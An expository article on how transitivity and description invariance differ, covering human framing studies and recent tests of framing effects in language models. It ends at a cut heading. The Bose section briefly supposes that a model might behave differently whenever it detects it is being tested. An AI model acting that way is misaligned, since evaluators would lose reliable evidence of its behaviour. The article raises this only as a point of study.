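# Preferences that are transitive under each framing but reversed across framings

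## Transitivity and description invariance as separate requirements

Theories of rational choice place several requirements on a person's preferences. The best known is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to also prefer tea to water. Another is description invariance, which requires someone who prefers tea to coffee to keep that preference under any equivalent description of the two drinks. A person can satisfy one of these requirements and violate the other. For example, they can rank a set of options transitively whenever a question takes one form, and in the opposite order whenever it takes another. Psychologists have studied reversals of this kind in people since around 1970, and researchers have more recently put similar questions to language models.

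### Preferences, rankings and framings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, which distinguishes "she prefers a to b" from the impersonal claim that a is better than b. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she finds a at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, she also finds a at least as good as c. Preferences that are complete and transitive rank the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. People often manage without complete preferences. For example, a diner who knows which of five dishes she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four.

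The most striking failure of transitivity is a cycle, in which the agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The standard argument against cycles is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector has cyclic preferences over three stamps and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She starts with stamp a, pays to swap it for c, pays again to swap c for b, and pays a third time to get a back, which leaves her 30 cents poorer. The argument works only if stamps and money combine into packages she can compare, and every swap she likes is worth some non-zero sum to her.

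A framing is one way of presenting a choice, through its wording, the order or labels of the options, the form of answer, or the surrounding task. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic distinguishes two requirements. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options produce the same ranking, and procedure invariance requires the same of equivalent ways of asking, such as choosing between two things and putting a price on each. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, the philosophers Natalie Gold and Christian List (2004) use "framing effect" for a violation of either requirement.

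If a shopper's income and every price double, she can afford exactly the same baskets of goods as before, although every number in the description has changed. In consumer theory, economists take it for granted that she will buy the same basket. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, used this example to show how much economists rely on invariance.

### Four combinations

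Three options and two framings are enough to prove that neither transitivity nor invariance implies the other. The options are a, b and c, the framings are F and G, and "a > b" means that the chooser prefers a to b. In each framing, she compares all three pairs and may not declare a tie. The table gives one example for each combination of satisfying or violating the two requirements.

| Case | Answers in F | Answers in G | Transitive in both framings? | Same preferences in both? |
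|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking twice | a > b, b > c, a > c | a > b, b > c, a > c | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed ranking | a > b, b > c, a > c | b > a, c > b, c > a | Yes | No |
| Same cycle twice | a > b, b > c, c > a | a > b, b > c, c > a | No | Yes |
| Cycle in one framing only | a > b, b > c, a > c | a > b, b > c, c > a | No | No |

A chooser whose ranking reverses between framings can be fully transitive within each framing and still violate description invariance on every pair. Suppose she ranks a over b over c under F, and c over b over a under G. Her three pairwise choices under each framing contain no cycles. One common measure of rank correlation is the number of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. These rankings disagree on all three pairs, so their correlation is (0 − 3)/3 = −1, the lowest possible value.

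A chooser who has the same preference cycle in both framings gives identical answers each time, but those answers never form a ranking. The rank correlation between framings is therefore undefined, even though her answers agree on all three pairs.

The requirements have one logical link. If a chooser satisfies invariance, she gives the same answers under F and G, so a cycle in one framing also appears in the other. A cycle that appears in only one framing is therefore evidence against invariance as well as transitivity. The absence of cycles does not show whether invariance holds. Three forced choices can produce eight patterns, six of them rankings and two of them cycles, so there are 64 possible pairs of patterns across two framings. Of these pairs, 36 contain no cycle. Only 6 of those 36 have the same ranking in both framings, and the other 30 violate invariance.

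The point holds for any number of options. Suppose a chooser gives each option x a value v(x, F) under framing F and a value v(x, G) under framing G, and always picks the option with the higher value. Her choices are transitive within each framing, because "greater than" is a transitive relation, however much the two sets of values differ. They satisfy description invariance only if both sets put the options in the same order.

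An experiment can confuse the two failures if it does not ask about every pair in every framing. Suppose an experimenter asks the chooser with the reversed ranking about a and b, and about b and c, under F, but about a and c under G. She answers a > b, b > c and c > a. Her answers look like a cycle, but her preferences are not cyclic in either framing.

Having a ranking in each framing also does not protect her from the stamp dealer if the dealer controls the framing. She will pay to exchange c for a under F, then pay to exchange a for c under G. After these two trades, she has what she started with, less the two payments.

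### Why theories left invariance unstated

Textbooks list transitivity among the axioms of rational choice but usually omit invariance, because it is built into the standard notation. Mathematicians write a preference relation as a set of ordered pairs of options, with (a, b) in the set when the agent prefers a to b. The pairs contain only options, so if "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die" describe the same treatment, swapping one phrase for the other does not change the set. If a person prefers a to b under one description and b to a under another, her set contains both (a, b) and (b, a) instead of being split into two rankings. This violates asymmetry, which logicians usually treat as part of the meaning of strict preference.

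To state invariance as a condition that someone might violate, a theorist needs a separate preference relation for each framing and a rule for deciding which descriptions refer to the same option. Invariance then means that all the relations are the same. Theorists who define preferences over the options themselves assume invariance before stating any axioms. Arrow, borrowing the logicians' term "extensionality", described it as an element of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it".

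Slovic concludes that a person's preferences cannot be represented as the maximisation of utility unless they are stable across equivalent descriptions and procedures. This is true of a single utility function meant to cover every framing. But a chooser whose ranking reverses across framings still has a utility function within any one framing, so a test confined to that framing will not reveal the reversal.

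### The order of the axioms

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made invariance explicit in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). They identified four substantive assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, and ranked them from least to most compelling as standards of rational choice.

Cancellation, the lowest-ranked requirement, allows a chooser to ignore any state of the world in which her options have the same outcome. If she prefers prize A to prize B, she should prefer "A if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "B if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing", because she gets nothing either way if it stays dry. Many theorists had already given up cancellation in response to counterexamples from Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

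Tversky and Kahneman observe that transitivity is likely to hold when people evaluate each option separately, and may fail when the consequences of an option depend on the alternative it is compared with. They give the example of regret. A person who takes a sure gain over a gamble may later regret it, and how much she regrets it depends on which gamble she turned down. Several economists had built theories of choice on regret that permit cycles but keep invariance. These theories therefore allow the case that looks strangest in the table, the same cycle in both framings.

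Dominance ranks above transitivity. It requires the chooser to take an option that is better than another in some state of the world and at least as good in every other state. Invariance ranks highest. Tversky and Kahneman say everyone has accepted it, and they rank it first because changes in form that leave the outcomes untouched give nobody a reason to choose differently. A theorist can defend a cycle by pointing to something the chooser cares about, such as regret, but has no similar defence for someone who changes her mind when only the words have changed. By this ordering, a chooser whose ranking reverses across framings violates a more basic principle than one with a steady cycle, although a search for cycles would detect only the second violation.

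Description invariance is appealing partly because, under this definition, it covers only descriptions that the chooser herself, on reflection, would regard as descriptions of the same problem. Once she agrees that they are, it is hard to see how she could justify treating them differently. The dispute is then about which descriptions qualify.

Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways a person could satisfy invariance. One is to translate every description into a standard form before evaluating the options, much as the visual system presents a white plate as round and white when we see it from an angle in dim light. They conclude that people do not do this spontaneously with the objects of choice. The other is to value gambles strictly in proportion to money and probability, so that regrouping or relabelling the outcomes cannot change the total. People do not do this either. Earlier theorists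 had dropped cancellation or transitivity, hoping to keep one theory as both a standard for choice and a description of it. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this strategy cannot be extended to invariance, because people regularly violate it and any acceptable standard must include it.

### Which changes of framing are pure redescriptions

Researchers apply the word "framing" to changes of several kinds, and not all of them leave the options alone.

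The simplest ways to redescribe a choice are to reorder or relabel the options. Listing b before a, or swapping the labels 1 and 2, doesn't change the options themselves. Someone who picks an option because of its place in the list or its label shows a position effect. Order or labels sometimes carry information, as when readers reasonably assume that a list runs from most to least recommended, but an experimenter can rule this out by shuffling the list and telling people it was shuffled.

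A rewording is a pure redescription when a reader can work out each version from the other. For example, beef that is 75% lean is 25% fat, and the chance of dying in an operation is one minus the chance of surviving it. If one version leaves out something the other mentions, or hints at what the speaker would choose, the two may not be equivalent.

Changing the form of answer changes the question people are asked about the options, but not how the options are described. An assumption about the chooser connects the questions, for instance that someone who prices a ticket at $10 is indifferent between the ticket and $10. Gold and List recount an experiment by Tversky and colleagues on two candidates for an engineering job, each with a score for technical knowledge and a score for human relations. When people chose between the candidates, 65% took the one with more technical knowledge. Other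 people saw the same scores with one missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally suitable. Their answers implied that only 34% rated the technically stronger candidate higher. This difference violates procedure invariance and does not come from how the candidates were described.

Gold and List nevertheless treat both violations as one phenomenon. In their model, a person reaches a decision by considering a series of background propositions, accepting whatever follows from those she has already accepted. A framing effect occurs when different presentations lead her to consider the propositions in different orders, and those orders lead to different decisions. The order can affect her decision only if there is some hidden inconsistency among the propositions she is disposed to accept, but this doesn't require a cycle among the options.

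Changing the surrounding task is the least certain case of redescription. Someone choosing between a load of wood and a crate of bricks will want the wood if she needs heat and may want the bricks if she needs a shelter. If an experimenter moves that choice from a story about a cold night to one about a building site, the options keep their names but their usefulness changes, so a reversed ranking may not violate invariance. A change of task counts as a redescription only if it doesn't affect what the options are worth, and the experimenter has to argue for that in each case.

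### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

Everything so far assumes that a person asked the same question twice gives the same answer. People often don't, so researchers work with choice probabilities. P(a, b) is the share of repeated trials in which the chooser takes a over b or, for a language model, the probability the model assigns to choosing a. Transitivity can be defined in more than one way using these probabilities.

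- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least 1/2, then P(a, c) is at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, P(a, c) is at least as large as the larger of P(a, b) and P(b, c).

The appropriate version depends on why the answers vary. One explanation is that the chooser has a single fixed ranking but sometimes makes a mistake. Weak stochastic transitivity then holds as long as she errs on each pair less than half the time. The strong version needs a further assumption, such as that mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between two options grows. The alternative is a mixture of rankings, in which the chooser makes no mistakes but answers from different transitive rankings on different occasions.

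Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the difference with a story about a doctoral student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two places for each meeting. Each pair of places comes up 30 times. She picks the alumni center (a) over the library (b) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (c) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times, so her majority choices form a cycle. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place nearer her classroom. Her rankings are a, b, c on Monday, b, c, a on Wednesday and c, a, b on Friday. All three are transitive, and the cycle exists only in the totals. Voting theorists have known this paradox since 1785, when Condorcet described it with three voters in place of three days.

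Another student, Bob, has an adviser whose choices look far more sensible.

| | P(a, b) | P(b, c) | P(a, c) | Weak version | Strong version | Could a mixture of rankings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Holds | Fails | No |

The last column follows from a short argument. Any ranking that puts a above b and b above c must put a above c. If a ranking drawn at random has a above b with probability P(a, b) and b above c with probability P(b, c), then both are true with probability at least P(a, b) + P(b, c) − 1, so P(a, c) must be at least that large. For Jim's adviser the minimum is 1/3, and her P(a, c) is exactly 1/3. For Bob's adviser the minimum is 0.8, but her P(a, c) is only 0.7. Mathematicians call this condition the triangle inequality. With forced choices among at most five options,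 satisfying it for every triple also guarantees that some mixture of rankings fits. A noisy single ranking does fit Bob's adviser if she ranks a over b over c and errs 10% of the time between a and b, 10% between b and c, and 30% between a and c.

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that violations of weak stochastic transitivity do not show that anyone has intransitive preferences. They applied the triangle inequality to 107 sets of answers from earlier studies, many of them designed to find cycles. Twelve sets fell outside the permitted range, four of them by a statistically significant margin, which is about what chance would produce. The test treats the answers as independent draws from a stable distribution, but the researchers concede that some of the older experiments let people revisit and change their answers. Forced choice is another complication, because a person who is indifferent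 must still pick something. She chooses each option about half the time, and small samples of such choices easily produce majority cycles by chance.

*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) points out that papers use the term "random utility model" for both accounts of variable choice. Econometricians usually mean a fixed utility for each option plus random noise. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober mean utilities that are themselves random, which is mathematically equivalent to a mixture of strict rankings. The two meanings overlap when noise attaches to each option, because every draw then produces a temporary ranking, but they differ when errors attach to particular pairs, as they do for Bob's adviser on the noisy account.

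Counting cycles will not settle which account is right. Even someone who answers three comparisons by tossing a coin produces a cycle only one time in four. Ariel Rubinstein and Uzi Segal (2012) show more generally that procedures with a random element yield transitive answers fairly often, so a low count does not establish that the chooser has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes.

Variable answers complicate the test of invariance too. A framing can move P(a, b) from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the ranking, because a is still chosen more often than b. A single answer in each framing is even weaker evidence that the ranking has changed. If a chooser has one fixed ranking and errs independently on 10% of her answers, two answers about the same pair will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) even when the framing has no effect. At an error rate of 25%, which some reanalyses of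 human choices have had to allow, they will disagree 37.5% of the time. To attribute a reversal to the framing, an experimenter needs to know how often the same chooser reverses her answer when the question is repeated in the same framing.

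## The disease problem and other two-option choices

In the best-known test of description invariance, people choose between two public-health programmes. Psychologists have repeated it many times since 1981, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. Nearly all of these experiments offer only two options at a time. They can show whether a preference stays the same when the wording changes, but not whether the chooser's preferences are transitive.

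### The 1981 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease likely to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes and had to treat the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read about lives saved, and another read about deaths.

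| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | A: 200 people will be saved | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that nobody will be | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | C: 400 people will die | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, as are B and D. Someone whose preference did not depend on the wording would choose the sure programme both times or the risky one both times, but the majority choice changed with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

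Either choice is reasonable in itself. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a cautious person may prefer the certain result while a bolder one prefers the gamble. The students violated invariance because their caution depended on whether the question mentioned survivors or deaths.

Another pair of problems produced a similar result with money, and one participant in ten played for real. In a group of 81 people, 42% chose a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $45. Another 85 people read about a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would receive $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. The overall chances are again 25% and 20% (0.25 × 0.8), but 74% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judged the second stage as if they had already reached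 it, which made the $30 look certain.

### How prospect theory produces the switch

Tversky and Kahneman explained these reversals with prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. Expected utility theory assigns a value to each final outcome, whereas in prospect theory people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, which the wording of a problem can move. When readers learn that 200 of the 600 people will be saved, their reference point is that all 600 die, so they count survivors as gains. If the problem instead says that 400 people will die, the reference point is that everyone lives, and readers count deaths as losses.

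The theory also holds that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. This makes people cautious about gains, because saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200. It also makes them take risks to avoid losses, because 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400.

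A formula shows how this reverses the choice. Suppose the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the sure programme has the higher value. Now suppose the value of a loss is minus the square root of the number of deaths. The certain death of 400 people is worth −20, and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the risky programme has the higher value.

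Prospect theory also includes loss aversion and decision weights. Loss aversion, the idea that losses hurt more than equal gains please, plays no role here, because the options in each wording are either both gains or both losses, and doubling the pain of every loss would leave their order unchanged. Decision weights replace the stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. This makes the gamble less attractive when the outcomes are gains and more attractive when they are losses, so it pushes choices in the same direction as the curved value function. If values and weights were both proportional to the stated numbers, the wording would make no difference.

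Adding a third programme to this calculation produces the pattern that is the subject here, a complete ranking that reverses between framings. Suppose the new programme has a 1/2 probability of saving 400 people and a 1/2 probability of saving nobody. It also saves 200 people on average. The same square-root formulas give these values:

| Programme | Value when described as lives saved | Value when described as deaths |
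|---|---|---|
| 200 saved for certain | 14.1 | −20.0 |
| 1/2 probability of saving 400 | 10.0 | −19.3 |
| 1/3 probability of saving 600 | 8.2 | −16.3 |

The programmes are in order from best to worst by the first column of values and from worst to best by the second, and neither ranking contains a cycle. The standard explanation of the disease problem therefore assumes that choices are transitive within each framing. The 1981 experiment did not test this assumption, because it had no third programme.

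### Two options cannot form a cycle

A preference cycle needs at least three options. When someone must choose between two options, either answer ranks them without contradiction. If an experiment included only two of ten vaccines, researchers could not tell from a participant's choice whether she had cyclic preferences over all ten or a strict ranking of them.

In the disease problem, the majority prefers A to B and D to C. These preferences form a cycle only if we assume invariance, which makes B as good as D and C as good as A. That assumption comes from the experimenter, who knows that the programmes are identical. Nobody in the experiment compared A with C or B with D, so the result is evidence against invariance alone.

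A third programme would have made a cycle possible. The experiment would still have had another limitation, because each student saw only one wording.

### How many people reverse their preference

The percentages in the 1981 experiment describe two groups, and nobody in either group had the opportunity to reverse. If the groups were alike, and if each person had a definite answer to each wording, the percentages still fit very different populations. Here are two of them:

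| What people would choose if they saw both wordings | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure when told of survivors, risky when told of deaths | 50% | 72% |
| Risky when told of survivors, sure when told of deaths | 0% | 22% |
| Sure both times | 22% | 0% |
| Risky both times | 28% | 6% |

Both populations would produce the published figures of 72% and 22%. In one, half the people reverse. In the other, 94% do, including many who move opposite to the direction prospect theory predicts. A smaller shift leaves an even wider range of possible reversal rates. If 54% of one group and 48% of another choose the sure option, the share of people who would reverse could be anywhere from 6% to 98%.

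Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, complains that researchers ignore the quarter of participants in the original experiment who did not show the effect. His wider point is fair, since prospect theory fails to predict a substantial minority of the choices. But we can't count how many participants showed the effect, because each of them saw only one wording. Someone who chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved might have chosen it under the other wording too, or might have switched to the sure programme. When discussing a related pair of gambles, Tversky and Kahneman say that their theory predicts a shift in the choices of a group and does not require every individual to reverse.

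Comparing separate groups can show that individuals would reverse their preferences if one of the groups is unanimous. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two choices on the same page. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000. The most common answer, given by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together amount to a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, and so are better on both outcomes. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these two totals to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. If the groups were alike, almost everyone in the 73% would have changed their answer on seeing the totals.

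The more direct method is to show the same person both wordings. Kühberger reports that framing experiments vary in whether they do this, in their subject matter, and in how they present the risk. In a 2018 meta-analysis, he and a colleague found that most such variations changed the size of the effect but did not eliminate it. But a person who sees both wordings may notice that the second question repeats the first and match her answers to look consistent. She may also contradict herself through carelessness alone.

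### Replications

The effect has proved reliable, although later estimates are usually smaller than the original. *Investigating variation in replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, reports the results of the Many Labs project, in which 36 teams repeated a set of well-known experiments. They found a clear effect in the disease problem, but it was distinctly smaller than in 1981. They concluded that, across all the experiments, successful replication depended more on the effect under study than on the sample or the setting.

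Moral judgments also change with positive or negative wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an average effect of half a standard deviation when different people saw each wording. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the analysis also found signs that studies that found an effect were more likely to be published.

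The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test whether the effect would survive when the problem was no longer imaginary. In September and October 2020, the political scientist Brian Gaines gave 1,000 Americans a version about pandemic restrictions. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that the sure option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when described by lives saved than when described by deaths. A difference this small could easily be chance, whereas the gap in 1981 was 50 points.

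Gaines's data do not support the idea that people reason more carefully about a danger they know. The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of Covid and 6 points among those who did not, although the first group was too small for a firm conclusion. He also compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020. None matched the original effect, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another successful replication from 2021, in which the effect appeared with both real and hypothetical diseases. Gaines's wording may have weakened the effect, because he accidentally made it easier to see that the two programmes saved the same number of people on average.

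Some of Gaines's respondents read a version that gave both the deaths and the survivors. They chose the sure option slightly more often than people who read only about survivors. Each respondent gave only one answer, so the results cannot show which respondents would change their choice under a different framing.

People seem to acknowledge the inconsistency once they learn about it. Gaines recounts Kahneman's story that Tversky once gave the problem to a group of public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when he pointed out the contradiction in the group's answers. Some critics reply that readers take "200 people" to mean "at least 200", but Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, found that the effect persists with more precise wording.

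### A survival vote in two wordings

Experiments on language models can avoid the main weakness of the human studies. A researcher can give the same model both wordings many times, starting a new conversation each time so the model has no earlier answer to match.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, used this method with 82 models from 11 families. They asked each model how it would vote if it were a living person, 20 times in each of two wordings. The wordings differ in emphasis:

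- Personal wording: every living human must choose A or B. You will survive if you choose A. You will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people choose B.
- Collective wording: if more than half of people choose A, those who chose B will die. If more than half choose B, everyone will survive.

The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the personal wording and 68.8% with the collective wording. These figures count refusals and unclear answers as not choosing B. If we leave such answers out, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%. Families differed widely:

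| Family | Number of models | Chose B, personal wording | Chose B, collective wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

Wang and Zhang add up the answers within each model family, which usually hides what individual models did, but a few totals are one-sided enough to show it. The three Mistral models chose A 59 times in the personal wording, with one unclear answer, and B all 60 times in the collective wording, so all three reversed. The Claude models declined to choose in more than a quarter of trials, but all 210 of their clear answers to the personal wording were A, and all 200 to the collective wording were B.

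The shift was much smaller in trials where the model produced visible reasoning before answering. The share of B votes rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in those trials, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in the rest. With visible reasoning, the wording made B more likely but did not change the most common choice. Wang and Zhang did not report this comparison within the same models, so the difference may partly reflect which models produce visible reasoning.

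Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent and support this with a table of who lives and who dies. The table is right about most cases, but it fills several gaps in the wordings. If exactly half of people choose B, a B voter survives under the personal wording, but the collective wording does not cover a tie. Readers of the collective wording must also infer that A voters survive when A wins. The personal wording states this outright but describes only what will happen to "you", so readers must infer that other B voters face the same danger.

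A larger difficulty is that the best vote depends on how other people vote. In the disease problem, the number of deaths does not depend on other people's choices. Here, a voter who wants everyone to live has a good reason to choose B if she expects B to win. If she expects almost everyone to choose A, voting B would only add her own death. She can reasonably assume that other voters have read the same text, so if it emphasises personal survival, she should expect more votes for A.

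The results would justify those expectations. If the models' answers had been the votes in two real elections, B would have lost heavily under the personal wording and won comfortably under the collective one. A voter who wanted as many people as possible to survive under both wordings could therefore switch from A to B. The experiment shows that wording strongly influences these models, but it is weaker evidence than the disease problem that they violate description invariance. Asking each model to predict the vote, or telling it how many other people had chosen B, would help separate a change in expectations from a change in preference.

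### Rewordings and a baseline of plain paraphrases

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared framed questions with ordinary paraphrases to account for answers that would have changed even without the framing. Their benchmark contains 24,070 two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reworded each decision in three ways: narrating the situation in terms of particular values, emphasising short-term or long-term consequences, and making an option more vivid.

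On average, framing changed the decisions of three fairly small open models 28.6% of the time. Not all of these changes can be attributed to the framing, because paraphrasing the same situations also changed between 18% and 22% of decisions. Value-laden narration changed more, between 36% and 47% depending on the model. Vivid wording changed between 9% and 17%, no more than paraphrasing did, so counting every changed answer as a framing effect would wrongly suggest that vividness had an influence.

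Even the effect of value-laden narration is hard to interpret as a violation of invariance. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Hwang and colleagues say the facts remain the same, and the reworded cases scored highly on this in their quality checks. But a reader who saw only the second phrase could not tell that the post was harmful. Kühberger distinguishes emphasis framing of this kind, which highlights different considerations, from framing with equivalent options, and notes that description invariance does not apply to emphasis framing.

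### Moral dilemmas with yes and no exchanged

A simpler rewording reverses the question so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings. If X and Y are the only options, "Do you do X?" and "Do you do Y instead?" offer the same choice, and a consistent person who answers "no" to one will answer "yes" to the other.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that most of the models tested leaned towards "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" has rejected each course in favour of the other.

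Cheung and colleagues needed both versions of each question to separate a preference for the word "no" from omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. A person who prefers inaction will answer "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying. An experimenter who asked only the first question could not tell which preference explained the person's answer. The models showed both tendencies. People also showed omission bias, but more weakly.

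The project included four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The second, with 474 people, focused on the rewordings. The third, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that reversing the question in the Reddit dilemmas made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

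The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version its developer had further trained as a chatbot leaned towards inaction and towards "no". The version without that training did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This points to chatbot training as the likely cause, at least for this family of models.

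A model that answers "no" twice might have a different preference in each wording, or it might have one preference and a bias towards a particular answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these possibilities with 1.35 million trials on ten newer models and 20 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the sake of a greater benefit. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses this course when doing so requires the answer "yes", and p₋ the probability when it requires "no". Huang calculates two quantities:

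- Stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- Pull of the answer: b = p₊ − p₋

A model that endorses the course of action 20% of the time when doing so requires answering "yes", and 70% of the time when it requires answering "no", has a stance of −0.1 and a pull of −0.5. It is almost neutral about the dilemma but strongly biased toward answering "no".

The pull may come from the word or from its position, so Huang also varied which answer came first. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a position effect that favoured the last answer. Other models had a bias that this check could not reveal. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning at its lowest setting, appeared almost unbiased, with a pull of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a strong tendency (+0.42) to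 affirm whatever the question proposed, whether the question asked about approving or opposing.

Huang also measured each model's stance without two-option questions. The models rated how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, in 24 forms, and these ratings were fairly stable. Separately, the models wrote their decisions in their own words and another model classified them. The written decisions agreed well with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87), as did the stances Huang calculated from balanced pairs of yes/no questions.

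These results support the view that the model has a single underlying stance, which the form of the answer can push either way. Huang represents this with the formula p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where θ is the model's stance, m is the strength of the push, s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. If m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model with a neutral stance endorses the course 88% of the time in one form and 12% in the other. A model with a stance of 0.8 endorses it more than 99% of the time in both. A reversal is most likely when the model is almost undecided, so an absence of reversals may only mean that the questions were easy for it. The inconsistency still affects a user who asks once and follows the advice.

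### Framing effects and famous experiments

The disease problem and its result appear in many textbooks, articles and websites. Language models' training data almost certainly includes them, so a model that reproduces the human pattern may be repeating descriptions of how people choose.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some prompts gave the textbook disease problem, and others gave a problem with the same structure about an invented logistics failure. For each problem, Bose either told the model it was taking part in a framing experiment or presented the question as a routine task. The table shows how much more often the model chose the sure option when the wording emphasised gains than when it emphasised losses. For people in 1981, the difference was 50 percentage points.

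| Problem | Routine task | Named as a framing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented problem | 2 points | 79 points |

The model reproduced the famous result only when the famous text came with the name of the experiment. Without the name, it chose the sure option almost every time in both wordings. With the name, it chose the sure option in 99% of trials about lives saved but only 38% of trials about deaths.

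Huang's point about easy questions raises a doubt about the "routine task" results. If the model strongly preferred the sure option, a moderate framing effect might not have changed its answer. In another of Bose's conditions, the prompt described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. The model then chose the sure option only about half the time, which left plenty of room for the wording to change its answers. The effect was still only 4 points on the textbook problem, and on the invented one it was 14 points in the opposite direction. This makes it less likely that a strong preference was hiding a human-like framing effect, although the added description may itself have changed how the model responded to the wording.

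Bose argues that the model was not recalling the published percentages, because the effect was larger on the invented problem, which had no published result. The model might instead have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments take risks to avoid losses, and applied it once it recognized the type of experiment. It might also behave differently whenever it detects that it is being tested. The comparison uses only one published problem and one invented problem, and all of the framing results come from one model.

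Recognition of this sort does not explain the other experiments on language models well. Wang and Zhang did not tell the models that they were studying framing, and still found very large effects. A model could not have copied the bias towards "no" from reports about people, because people barely show it. Bose proposes testing how much an experiment's name matters by giving models a false one, for example by telling a model that it is in a study of anchoring (the influence of an arbitrary number on an estimate) when the task tests something else. A model that then behaved like a participant in an anchoring study would be responding to the name and not the task.

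## Bets that people choose but price lower

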